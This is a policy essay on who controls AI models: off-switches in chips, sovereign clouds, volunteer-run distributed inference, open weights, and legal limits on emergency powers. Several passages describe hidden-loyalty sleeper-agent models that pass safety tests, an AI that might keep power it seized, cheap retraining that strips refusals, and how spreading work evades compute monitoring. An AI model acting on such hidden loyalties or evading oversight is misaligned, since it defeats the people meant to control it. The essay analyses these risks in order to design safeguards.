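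On 31 July 2025, before Congress had voted on proposals for tracking American chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip that the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American proposals. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. The accusation may have been partly a pretext, since China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. But the episode illustrates a drawback of the proposals, because even the prospect of a foreign off-switch gives buyers a reason to buy from other suppliers.

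Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's objections in a blog post the following week. He argued that a hidden control in a chip would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control, which hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. He compared it to the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in access for investigators, in which researchers found serious weaknesses. He considered features that let people find or wipe a lost phone acceptable because the owner chooses to use them.

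Nvidia has a large commercial interest in foreign sales, but its security argument against an off-switch is strong, because anyone who stole the signing keys could disable data centres around the world, including American ones. The argument is weaker against a location check, which cannot shut anything down. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in, and that customers could choose to install it. This suggests that the remaining dispute over location is more about whether a government may require the check than whether it is feasible.

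### What runs after an order to stop?

Foreign governments and companies have responded to these risks by buying sovereign clouds, which all the large American providers now sell. A useful test of each product is what would still run if the US government ordered the American supplier to stop supplying it. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys these products and distinguishes them mainly by who operates the machines.

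In the cheapest arrangement, the American company still runs everything, but the customer holds the encryption keys. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for example, lets customers keep their keys outside its systems and withdraw them at any time. This protects well against an order to hand over stored data, but not against an order to stop the service, because Microsoft still owns the machines. Customers must also add confidential computing to keep the provider from reading their prompts.

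In April 2025 Smith tried to reassure European customers by promising that Microsoft would contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe "using all legal avenues available", as Fortune reported. He also promised to keep backup copies of Microsoft's software in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. flyingpenguin's *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers* objects that the promise to sue covers orders to stop service but not orders to produce data. Even if Microsoft challenged an order to stop service, it would presumably have to obey while the case continued, unless a judge suspended the order.

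The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, is separate from Amazon's other regions. Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, and EU residents operate it. AWS says that the cloud can run without a connection to the rest of the world and that its European staff can get a copy of the source code in an emergency. But the parent company is still subject to orders from US courts and agencies, and if it passed one on, the German managers would have to decide whether to obey their owner.

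In a partner-operated cloud, a local company runs the American provider's software. In France, S3NS, which is mostly owned by the defence company Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, which is owned by Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. Both have sought qualification under SecNumCloud, a French security standard that requires protection from non-European law. If the US government ordered Google to stop supporting S3NS, the French staff could keep the existing machines running. But they would lose updates, including fixes for newly discovered security flaws, so the service would become less secure over time.

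Some customers go further and buy a disconnected cloud, which runs the American software in the customer's own building with no link to the supplier. Britain's intelligence agencies and Malaysia have such arrangements. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of these systems really are, and a European think tank warned in 2026 that many European defence agencies might still be exposed to an American cut-off.

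A fully domestic provider, such as OVHcloud in France or Hetzner in Germany, does not need an American company to operate its service, though it still buys American chips. An export ban would leave its existing machines running but stop it from replacing or adding to them.

| Arrangement | Ordered to hand over data | Ordered to stop |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud, customer-held keys | Supplier has only encrypted files, unless it can read data in use | Nothing runs |
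| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Parent company may face an order; staff in Europe have the access | Could run technically; legally uncertain |
| American software, local operator | Order must go through the local company's own courts, unless the supplier has access | Runs, but without updates |
| Disconnected cloud | Supplier normally has nothing to give | Runs until it needs updates, parts or a new licence |
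| Domestic provider | Outside American reach, unless it does business there | Runs on its existing chips |

These answers concern the machines, but a customer using a closed AI model also depends on its developer. The June 2026 order named two models, so where a customer's data was stored made no difference. A French ministry that used Fable 5 through an American cloud would have lost access to the model even if the ministry's files were in Paris and it held the encryption keys. A local operator could keep running a closed model only if it already had usable weights on its own machines and did not need the developer to renew a licence. Most developers are reluctant to hand over weights on those terms. OpenAI's programme for other countries, for instance, offers local data centres and adapted versions of its models, but customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems.

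### European policy

European governments disagree about how much protection to demand. France and Germany consider a data centre sovereign only if it is legally shielded from access by foreign authorities, according to DLA Piper's *Why your AI is only as sovereign as your cloud* (2025). Britain and Italy accept that most cloud services will be American or Chinese and ask instead for contracts, encryption and local storage to make them trustworthy. This disagreement has for years delayed the EU's planned security certificate for cloud services. France already requires companies of critical national importance, such as defence contractors and utilities, to use fully sovereign clouds in France.

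In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender to buy up to €180 million of sovereign cloud services and published a scale for scoring the bidders' independence. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act takes a similar approach, with four tiers that require more European ownership and local operation as the work becomes more sensitive. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* predicts that the act will keep non-European companies from operating the cloud for the most sensitive work.

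A tiered rule fits the evidence better than a single standard, because an American order to stop service would inconvenience a city's museum website but endanger a hospital network or an army. Tiers based on the owner's nationality could still miss the most important dependence, which is on foreign technology. A European company that runs an American model on American chips might reach a high tier because of its ownership and still lose its main product in one evening if the United States ordered a stop.

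### Is full independence worth the cost?

Critics of strict rules argue that they guard against an unlikely event but are certain to have serious drawbacks. American companies provide about 75 per cent of the world's cloud services, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), which warns that many governments now impose restrictions that go well beyond requiring strong security and local storage. DLA Piper notes that European providers cannot yet match the American and Chinese services, so a company barred from using those services also loses access to the latest AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that for countries behind the leading edge, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it.

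Building at home can also fail. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or similar setbacks in 12 per cent of all projects, and in about a quarter of those in France, Ireland and the Netherlands. These figures rely on press reports, so they may partly reflect how open each country is. The American sovereign products are also more expensive and harder to operate than the ordinary clouds.

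The opposite criticism is that these products appear to solve the problem but leave the buyer dependent. Meinhardt and colleagues find that they often change how buyers depend on American companies without ending that dependence. Nvidia, for example, has supplied or supported national "AI factories" in at least 25 countries, and the owners of these facilities would have to rewrite much of their software to switch to another chip. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare the sellers to the Western oil companies that held exclusive concessions in the twentieth-century Middle East. Host governments were formally sovereign over the land, but foreign companies controlled production. Yew and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to extract something the country already had, whereas AI companies present themselves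 as bringing the resource with them. A modern government may therefore have less to bargain with, since the supplier can build somewhere else.

A provider's own business decisions can also cause interruptions. In April 2026 OpenAI shelved its planned data centre project in Britain, with no sanction or export rule involved. A country that prepares only for an order from the American government would be unprepared for a business decision with much the same effect.

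Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries keep a deliberately small amount of hardware under their own control, mainly by pooling computing capacity, so that they could leave a foreign supplier if they had to. This looks like better value than building a full domestic industry. The ICC and Nayara recovered from their cut-offs mainly because email is easy to replace. A government can make part of its AI work similarly replaceable by keeping an open-weight model ready on machines that it or a local company runs. Such a model would usually perform worse than the best American one, but it could keep essential services going.

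A country needs a fallback in place before a shutdown order arrives. One that started buying chips the night Fable 5 went offline would still have been waiting for delivery when the model returned.

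## Does distributed deployment remove these forms of control?

Spreading a model over many machines makes it hard to shut down only if independent owners have working copies. If one company owns all the machines, its home government can still stop every copy with one order. Volunteers can jointly run a large model over the internet, often slowly, but only after a developer releases the weights. Once independent owners have the weights, nobody can withdraw the model if it proves dangerous.

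### Four ways to spread a model

One owner can run the same model on several clouds or in several countries, as Anthropic does with Claude. If a fire, a drone or a host state disables one site, the others can keep running. But *An Architecture for Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that one provider normally operates inference even when it uses many sites. That provider can stop every copy, and its home state can force it to, as happened with Fable 5 under the June 2026 order.

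An open-weight release creates many owners, each with a full copy. Volunteers can divide one model among their machines, so that no volunteer could run it alone. *Petals* (2022) described an early system of this kind. An owner can also divide the weights, or the key that decrypts them, among several parties so that a set number must agree before anyone can run the model. Bostrom's jointly held off-switch works on a similar principle.

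The developer usually has the most say in which of these arrangements is used. If it keeps the weights secret, nobody else can run independent copies, whatever its customers or their governments would prefer.

### Open-weight copies as protection against a cut-off

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines has all four powers over that copy but none over anyone else's. An order to the developer does not affect that copy, but the person's government can still seize the machines. If they rent machines instead, the cloud provider can cut them off.

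A small organisation can afford the hardware. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte. Most use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a small share of the parameters. This reduces the computation but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different ones.

*Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) cites a system that uses ordinary processors and graphics chips together to run a compressed version of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. The system generates about 16 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. However, it takes around 20 seconds to begin answering an 8,000-token prompt, so it would suit one patient user better than an office with many users.

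The owner of such a copy usually has to accept a weaker model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. That estimate is a year old and the gap varies by task, but the best closed models were still ahead in autumn 2026. A lag of a few months hardly matters for summarising documents, but it matters more for defending computer networks, because an attacker may have the newer model.

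The owner also depends on the developer for new versions. Many leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. A European ministry that adopts one is safe from an American order to its developer, but it relies on a Chinese company to keep publishing new models and on the Chinese government to keep allowing this. If the company stopped, the ministry's existing copy would still work.

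### How volunteers run one model together

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next. Only these numbers have to travel between layers, so different people can keep different layers on their own machines. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) explains how Petals does this.

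1. The user's computer converts the text into lists of numbers and finds a chain of volunteers' machines that together hold every layer.
2. The first machine runs its layers and sends the result to the second, which does the same, and so on down the chain.
3. The last machine returns its result to the user's computer, which chooses the next token.
4. The process repeats for each further token. Every machine keeps its earlier results, so it does not have to process the whole text again.

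The user's computer also keeps a copy of what it sent to each machine. If a volunteer disconnects, another with the same layers can rebuild the lost results and continue. So no single volunteer can stop the service, as long as someone else has the same layers. Users can also adapt the model to their work, but the changes stay on their own computers and don't affect other users.

The lists are small, about 24 kilobytes per token for a model the size of GPT-3. Delay matters more, because each token has to travel along the whole chain before the next can start. If eight machines hold the layers and a message takes 40 milliseconds from each machine to the next, including the return from the last to the first, each token takes 8 × 40 = 320 milliseconds, even if the computation takes no time. One user gets about 3 tokens a second and waits just over two minutes for an answer of 400 tokens, or roughly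 300 words.

Several users can share the chain, because one machine can work on one request while other machines work on different ones. This raises total output, but each user still waits 0.32 seconds per token.

Lengthening the chain does not help either. According to *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) by Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised AI, twice as many machines have room for twice as many requests, but each request must then pass through twice as many machines, so the total output stays the same. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts each copy of a model on as few machines as possible and uses the remaining machines for more copies. On seven graphics cards in separate data centres, it handled up to 3.6 times as many requests as an earlier system.

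### Published speeds

In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a model on three machines and measured the share of time spent on communication. It was 18 per cent when the machines were in one data centre and 57 per cent when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Their system, BloomBee, compresses the data and sends some of it while the machines are still computing.

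The table gives the speed for each user. For BloomBee and Cascadia, this is the total output divided by the number of requests running at once.

| System | Model and parameters | Machines | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2023 | Llama 2, 70 billion | 3 servers with a simulated delay of 100 milliseconds | 1.6 |
| Petals, 2023 | BLOOM, 176 billion | 14 servers in Europe and North America | 0.8 |
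| BloomBee, 2026 | LLaMA, 30 billion | 3 machines with simulated slow home connections | About 2 |
| Cascadia, 2026 | Inkling, 975 billion | 11 PCs with 64 gigabytes of memory each | About 0.7 |
| Shard, 2026 | GLM-5.2, 744 billion | 7 graphics cards in six US states | About 30, self-reported |

*Cascadia* (2026) shows that a mixture-of-experts design reduces the processing power needed to run a large model. The Inkling model uses only 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, so a group of PCs with modest processors can run it if they have enough combined memory.

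In *Shard*, leyten reports a much faster result than the others and gives the speed after each improvement. The plain method produced 1.87 tokens a second. leyten then added speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one trip along the chain. That raised the speed only to 1.99, and returning results directly to the start raised it to 2.94. The largest gain came from sending out new guesses before the earlier ones had come back, which raised the speed to 16.6. The remaining gain came from speeding up the small model.

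leyten published the cards' serial numbers, their internet addresses and the delays between them. Delphi Digital (2026), which researches crypto investments, considers this evidence real but was still waiting for outsiders to confirm the run, especially with many users at once. Speculative decoding also works best on predictable text, so some requests would probably run more slowly.

GLM-5.2 and Inkling, two of the largest models of 2026, can run without a data centre. Claude Fable 5 presumably could too, but only if Anthropic gave volunteers the model's weights.

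A slow network is still useful when nobody is waiting for an answer. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes how contributors ran DeepSeek-R1 split across their machines to help produce four million worked answers for training other models. They connected more than 1,250 graphics cards in three days.

### What a state gains and an owner loses

How an owner divides a model affects both the owner's risk of losing it and a state's chance of capturing it. As an example with hypothetical figures, suppose an owner uses five sites, a single state has a 5 per cent chance of seizing each one, and a seizure at one site does not make another more likely.

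If every site has a full, readable copy, the owner loses the model only if the state seizes all five, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003 per cent. But the state can run the model if it seizes at least one copy, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

If each site instead has a different fifth of the model, these probabilities swap, because the state needs all five parts and the owner cannot run the model after losing any one of them.

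The owner can also divide the model so that any three of five shares are enough to use it. If the state takes at least three, it has enough shares to use the model, and the owner is left with too few. The probability of this is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12 per cent.

| Arrangement | Owner can no longer run the model | State can run the model |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 5% | 5% |
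| Five full copies | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Five parts, all needed | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Five shares, any three sufficient | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Five parts, each held at two sites | 1.2% | 0.0009% |

The last row, with ten sites, is closest to a volunteer network such as Petals, because Petals relies on several machines holding each layer. The right-hand column hardly matters for an open-weight model, since any state can download the weights without seizing anything.

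These results depend heavily on the sites being independent. If all five belong to American companies, one US government order can reach them all. With a 5 per cent chance of such an order, the owner of five full copies has at least a 5 per cent chance of losing every one, about 160,000 times the figure in the table. Using data centres in five countries does not solve this if the same company runs them. The owner would need operators based in different countries as well as data centres in different countries.

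### Dividing a key

An owner who wants decryption to require the agreement of several parties would normally divide the key and store the encrypted weights whole. The usual method comes from Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). To require three of five parties, the owner chooses a curve of the form y = a + bx + cx², where a is the key and b and c are random numbers, and gives each party a different point on it. Any three points determine the curve and therefore the key, but two points are consistent with every possible key, so two parties together learn nothing about it. Real systems use the same idea with a finite set of numbers.

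Splitting the decryption key among several parties protects a stored model well but a running model much less. The machine normally needs the complete key to decrypt the weights, so whoever controls the machine can copy them unless confidential computing prevents it. Once the machine has the key, a party that withdraws its approval may be unable to stop the model until the next restart. Some methods compute on data that stays encrypted, but Delphi Digital considers them too computationally demanding for language models.

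Layer-splitting avoids this problem because nobody has to bring the weights together. Five governments could each run a fifth of a model's layers, and each could stop the whole model by disconnecting its machines. But the model would be slow, and a power cut in one country would stop it for everyone. Each government would also have to trust the others not to give away their layers.

### What stays in a few hands

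Volunteers still need chips. The researchers who built Petals, BloomBee and Parallax tested them on Nvidia chips, and leyten used Nvidia cards for Shard. Cascadia's PCs have Intel chips, and some networks use Apple computers, so volunteers have more choice than large data centres, though mostly among American companies. Nvidia cannot switch off a card it has already sold, because remote disabling does not yet exist, but export controls can limit who buys new cards.

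Training is harder to distribute than inference because the machines must exchange far more data. According to Epoch AI, a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, and training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over such connections with the simplest method would take 5,000 years. Better methods have let several groups train models with billions of parameters over the internet, but the largest models run on volunteers' networks came from companies with their own large clusters. Those companies decide whether to publish improved versions.

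Volunteers also need to download the software and weights, and most get them from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, or from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A government could order either site to remove a model, and could also order internet carriers to block a network's known addresses. People who already had the files could pass them on, but newcomers would find it harder to join.

### Would these networks have escaped the June order?

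The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* reported that, after the June 2026 order, crypto investors and software developers argued that AI should run on networks "no company or government can switch off". Traders began to buy tokens tied to such projects. But none of these networks could have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic had not released its weights, so they could only offer an open-weight substitute. leyten's record of the GLM-5.2 run dates from 18 June, when Fable 5 had been offline for six days.

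Delphi Digital illustrates the backers' case with a scenario in which Z.ai releases GLM-6, a model as capable as Mythos, and the US government bans companies from serving it. The large clouds refuse to host the model, and GitHub and Hugging Face delete it. By then thousands of copies exist, and their owners serve them through networks with no central authority that could be ordered to stop.

The prediction about copies is sound, because nobody could find and delete them all. The claim about central authorities is weaker, since an identifiable company or person runs a necessary part of several of the projects that Delphi Digital itself describes:

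- Venice, which it calls the sector's commercial success, is a centralised service that passes on users' requests.
- Darkbloom, from the American company Eigen Labs, uses a coordinator to send requests to other people's Macs. Each Mac has a whole model, so its owner could keep using it, but an order to Eigen Labs could end the public service.
- Chutes, from Rayon Labs, runs models on graphics cards that belong to members of Bittensor, a network that pays contributors in its own token. Chutes gets customers partly through OpenRouter, a company that could remove it from its listings.
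- Shard used a single coordinator for its demonstration, and every machine was in the United States. leyten had yet to build the part that would let anyone join.

The software described in mesh-llm's *Pool GPUs to run larger models* fits the claim better. Users' machines find each other without a coordinator or a cloud account, so no company could shut down the whole network by switching off its own servers. But each machine's owner is still subject to some country's laws.

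Bittensor's history also gives reason to doubt that distributed deployment removes these forms of control. In July 2024, the foundation that ran the network's ledger stopped all transactions after thieves took about $8 million in tokens. Members' machines could still run models, but nobody could be paid through the network until the foundation lifted the freeze. In April 2026 Sam Dare, whose company Covenant AI had built one of the network's best-known models, called Bittensor a fraud and left. Noda (2026), who writes for a blockchain services company, reports that the token lost 27 per cent of its value. The fall shows how much investors thought the network depended on one team, though Dare's accusation does not prove who controls Bittensor.

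The US government has tried to shut down software that nobody could delete. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where payments come from. GitHub removed the code and the project's website went offline. The program kept running, but people used it far less. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had no authority to sanction such unchangeable code, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That August, a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

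An AI network would probably be easier to suppress, because its volunteers would be running expensive machines specifically to serve the banned model. The government would not have to find them all if prosecuting a few persuaded most of the others to stop. Companies subject to the law would leave at once. A determined individual with a downloaded copy would be much harder to stop, and would not need a network if the model fitted on one machine.

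### No recall

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter classifier, every user got the change because every request went through machines that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have offered the same classifier, but anyone who wanted to use the blocked technique would have left the classifier off.

A developer also cannot withdraw a model by deleting the original once other people have copies. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, from its Hugging Face page, but a copy soon appeared elsewhere on the same site.

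The safeguards that developers train into a model are also easy to remove from a published copy. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (*BadLlama*, 2023) spent less than $200 retraining a version of Meta's Llama 2 so that it stopped refusing harmful requests, while keeping its general abilities largely intact. A government that later discovered a dangerous use could prosecute people for it, but could not take the ability away from everyone who had the model.

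### Less monitoring and more places to steal from

When people run a model on their own machines, nobody checks it for abuse the way AWS checks Fable 5, and leyten deliberately built Shard without a content filter. Regulators would also lose information because, as Ansari notes, cloud companies' billing records do not cover machines that people own. In cooperative clouds, software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but it becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the work over several providers.

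Users of a shared network don't necessarily gain privacy when nobody has the job of checking their requests for abuse. Each volunteer's machine must decrypt the numbers it works on, and Delphi Digital cites research from 2025 that reconstructed prompts from such numbers with over 90 per cent accuracy. A dishonest volunteer could therefore read a user's request.

A volunteer can also alter answers or substitute a cheaper model. According to Delphi Digital, proving mathematically that the volunteer did neither takes about 150 seconds per token for Llama 3, so networks mostly rely on statistical checks that catch some cheating.

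Every additional readable copy of a closed model is another target for thieves. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. An owner can reduce this risk by encrypting the copies and dividing the key among several parties, but too few of them may agree to release it when the owner needs it.

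### What independent copies prevent

Defenders of open weights reply that central control has already caused harm, because the June order cut off users the government had no complaint about. If thousands of organisations had owned copies, no government or company could have cut them all off at once, and nobody could have commandeered all their systems. A developer can also change the model behind its own service overnight, for example to favour a political party, but the owner of a copy decides whether to install the new version.

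The reply is convincing for ordinary work, where a slightly weaker model is good enough and misuse does limited damage. It is much less convincing for a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, because the copies that protect users from being cut off would also protect the attacker.

Developers can publish some models and keep others on their own servers. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a version to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach the danger level it calls "High". Such tests have to be right the first time, because if OpenAI later found a danger it had missed, it could warn people but the copies would remain in use.

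## Who should hold these powers, and under what limits?

Even Anthropic, which had to withdraw two models under the June 2026 order, thinks a government should be able to stop a dangerous AI system. The dispute is about who decides, on what evidence, and who can overrule them. A government's power to stop a model is defensible if a court can review each order within days. The powers to copy, alter and direct a very capable system need further limits, because someone could use them in secret and for much longer.

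### Four positions

The argument for giving the power to elected governments starts with the developer's incentives. A developer loses money every day its model is offline, and many of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not the developer's customers. Ministers answer to those people at elections and can give orders to every developer and cloud provider in the country. Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat in Britain's House of Lords, proposed an emergency shutdown power in 2026. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he called it a "democratically accountable means" of halting a runaway system, to be used only as a last resort.

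Developers accept part of this. On the night it withdrew Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but under a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions (quoted in Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected mainly to the power to direct. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, he did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

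The R Street Institute warns that the June order set a lasting precedent. Commerce acted without publishing criteria or giving notice, and any later administration could do the same to a company it found inconvenient.

The Pentagon dispute made Dario Amodei of Anthropic the best-known defender of a developer's right to refuse abusive uses. Refusal offers some protection when the government itself is the abuser. But one company's refusal achieves little if a rival takes the contract, as OpenAI did within hours. Voters also can't remove Amodei if he refuses uses he should allow. The right is easiest to defend if it only lets developers turn down work, leaving the government free to buy elsewhere.

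Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers enforce rules that governments write, although some providers compete with the developers they host. If providers could enforce only those rules, however, Microsoft would have had to keep serving Unit 8200 until some authority intervened. Providers could reasonably enforce their own terms as well if they published them, applied them to every customer and accepted outside review each time they cut a customer off.

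Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that no single person or small group, in a company or a government, should control a very capable system. They fear that anyone with such control would no longer need other people's cooperation, and that need has protected democracies from their own leaders.

### How AI could make a coup easier

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Obedient AI systems would have carried out the same orders without that reluctance.

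Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI could remove this protection. A head of state could gradually replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernisation, and competition with foreign armies would give commanders a reason to hurry. Once these systems could fight, watch opponents and keep the economy running, he would have little to fear from a mutiny or a general strike, and he could replace even the allies who had helped him.

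A developer's chief executive could train a hidden personal loyalty into a model. The model would pass its safety tests and act on the executive's behalf only when it had a chance to seize power. If AI systems did most of the work of building new ones, each generation could pass the loyalty to the next without any employee knowing, and an army could eventually buy a model that had it. Researchers have already trained small-scale "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular signal appears in the prompt.

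A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable system to themselves and use millions of copies of it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into military computers. They would not need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out.

The head of state in these examples relies on the power to direct a system, and the chief executive on the power to alter one. Neither has to shut anything down, so a law about emergency shutdowns would not prevent either plan. Davidson and colleagues recommend other safeguards:

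- Developers should write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions and their government contracts.
- Several independent groups should examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties.
- Security should be strong enough that even senior executives cannot secretly change a model or use a version without safeguards.
- Developers should share their best models, and information about what these can do, with several independent institutions.
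- Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.
- Governments should avoid merging developers into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

Some of these safeguards work against each other. Buying from several suppliers makes a hidden loyalty in one model less useful, but it also makes any one developer's refusal to take part in abuse less effective.

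### Doubts about the coup argument

The argument depends on machines that can do the work of soldiers and officials. In early 2026 Amodei did not consider Claude reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and drones still need people to arm, repair and supply them. If a ruler replaced part of his army, the rest could still resist him. Davidson and colleagues can answer that replacing part of an army may be enough, and that the rules have to be in place before the machines are deployed.

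Exclusive access also requires a large lead over everyone else. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a short time, which suggests that such leads are currently small. A developer whose models improved themselves might pull much further ahead, but nobody knows how far or how fast.

A plotter would also have to trust the AI. He could hardly ask many people to supervise it, because they might object to the coup. If the system had goals of its own, it might keep the power it had seized for him. This risk should deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead, and the result could be worse than an ordinary dictatorship.

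The safeguards also carry risks. A model that refuses to help with a coup has to judge which orders are lawful, and in a constitutional crisis the two sides will disagree about that. A wrong refusal could leave a legitimate government unable to act in an emergency. Sharing the best models more widely also makes them easier to steal. The coup argument is therefore more persuasive as a case for outside testing and several suppliers, which are useful anyway, than as a forecast.

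### What each limit would restrain

| Limit | Powers it restrains | Who could still evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute with stated grounds, evidence and appeal | A government's power to stop and direct | Officials who use another law or informal pressure |
| Court authorisation | A government's power to stop, copy, alter and direct | Officials who give the judge one-sided evidence; companies that act on their own |
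| Approval by several parties | Copying and altering, including by the developer | Approvers who collude; anyone with an unprotected copy |
| Independent auditors | None directly, but secret alteration becomes riskier | A company that shows the auditor a different version |
| International custody | All four powers, when one state tries to use them alone | The state where the machines stand; anyone with another copy |

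A statute can allow the government to act quickly. Under US food law, the Food and Drug Administration can order a recall if a product will probably cause serious harm and the company has declined to act voluntarily. The agency must offer the company a hearing within two days. A similar AI law would have required Commerce to defend its order by 14 June, two days after Fable 5 went offline. But it would not have covered the government's informal request to OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. To cover such requests, the law would have to require officials to put them in writing and publish them later.

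Court authorisation puts the decision partly outside the executive and can still allow for emergencies. For example, the US attorney general can start urgent foreign intelligence surveillance without a judge's approval but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court usually hears only the government's side. A court for AI orders would need its own technical advisers and someone to argue for the developer. It would not constrain a developer that altered its own model, since a company doesn't need a warrant to do that.

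Requiring several approvals could address that problem. The machines would run only weights and safeguards with valid digital signatures from, for example, three of five parties, which might be the developer's security team, its board, an outside auditor, a government evaluator and a civil society group. Attestation would let each party check that the machines enforced the rule. A chief executive acting alone could then not insert a hidden loyalty, and an official could not get a safeguard removed by pressuring one engineer. To avoid delaying urgent repairs, the rule could let the developer tighten safeguards by itself and require the other signatures only for loosening them.

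This would not prevent a shutdown. The developer could also keep an unprotected copy on other machines, so the rule would have to cover every place the developer stored usable weights. The approvers might sign whatever the developer sent them, especially if updates arrived every week.

Auditors have no power to stop a company, but they can make misuse harder to hide. They share a weakness with accounting firms, which are chosen and paid by the companies they audit. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors would also need a way to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use.

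International custody would put a system, or the keys to it, under several countries' joint control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. On a much smaller scale, the International Atomic Energy Agency today owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan that countries can buy from if politics interrupts their normal supply.

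Uranium is easier to keep in custody than model weights, because a guard can see that a container is missing, while copying weights leaves the original in place. Custodians of weights would have to trust or inspect everyone who had ever held a copy. Bostrom's jointly held off-switch is less demanding for custodians, because it gives foreign countries only a way to stop the machines.

### Emergency powers in Europe and the United States

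Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can already evaluate a general-purpose model and request that its provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that do not comply. Providers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. These powers cover only the EU market, so an American developer could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere.

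Britain has considered adding similar powers to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The most detailed text is Labour MP Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported it. It would let ministers create "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a compromise of important computer systems and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale harm to life or disruption of essential services.

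The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Data centres would need secure communication channels and regular shutdown drills. If officials closed a site or turned off a system to enforce these rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation. The amendment does not expressly provide this remedy against the minister's original direction, though the operator could probably seek ordinary judicial review. The amendment also requires that a compromise has happened, so it would not cover a model that was merely likely to cause one.

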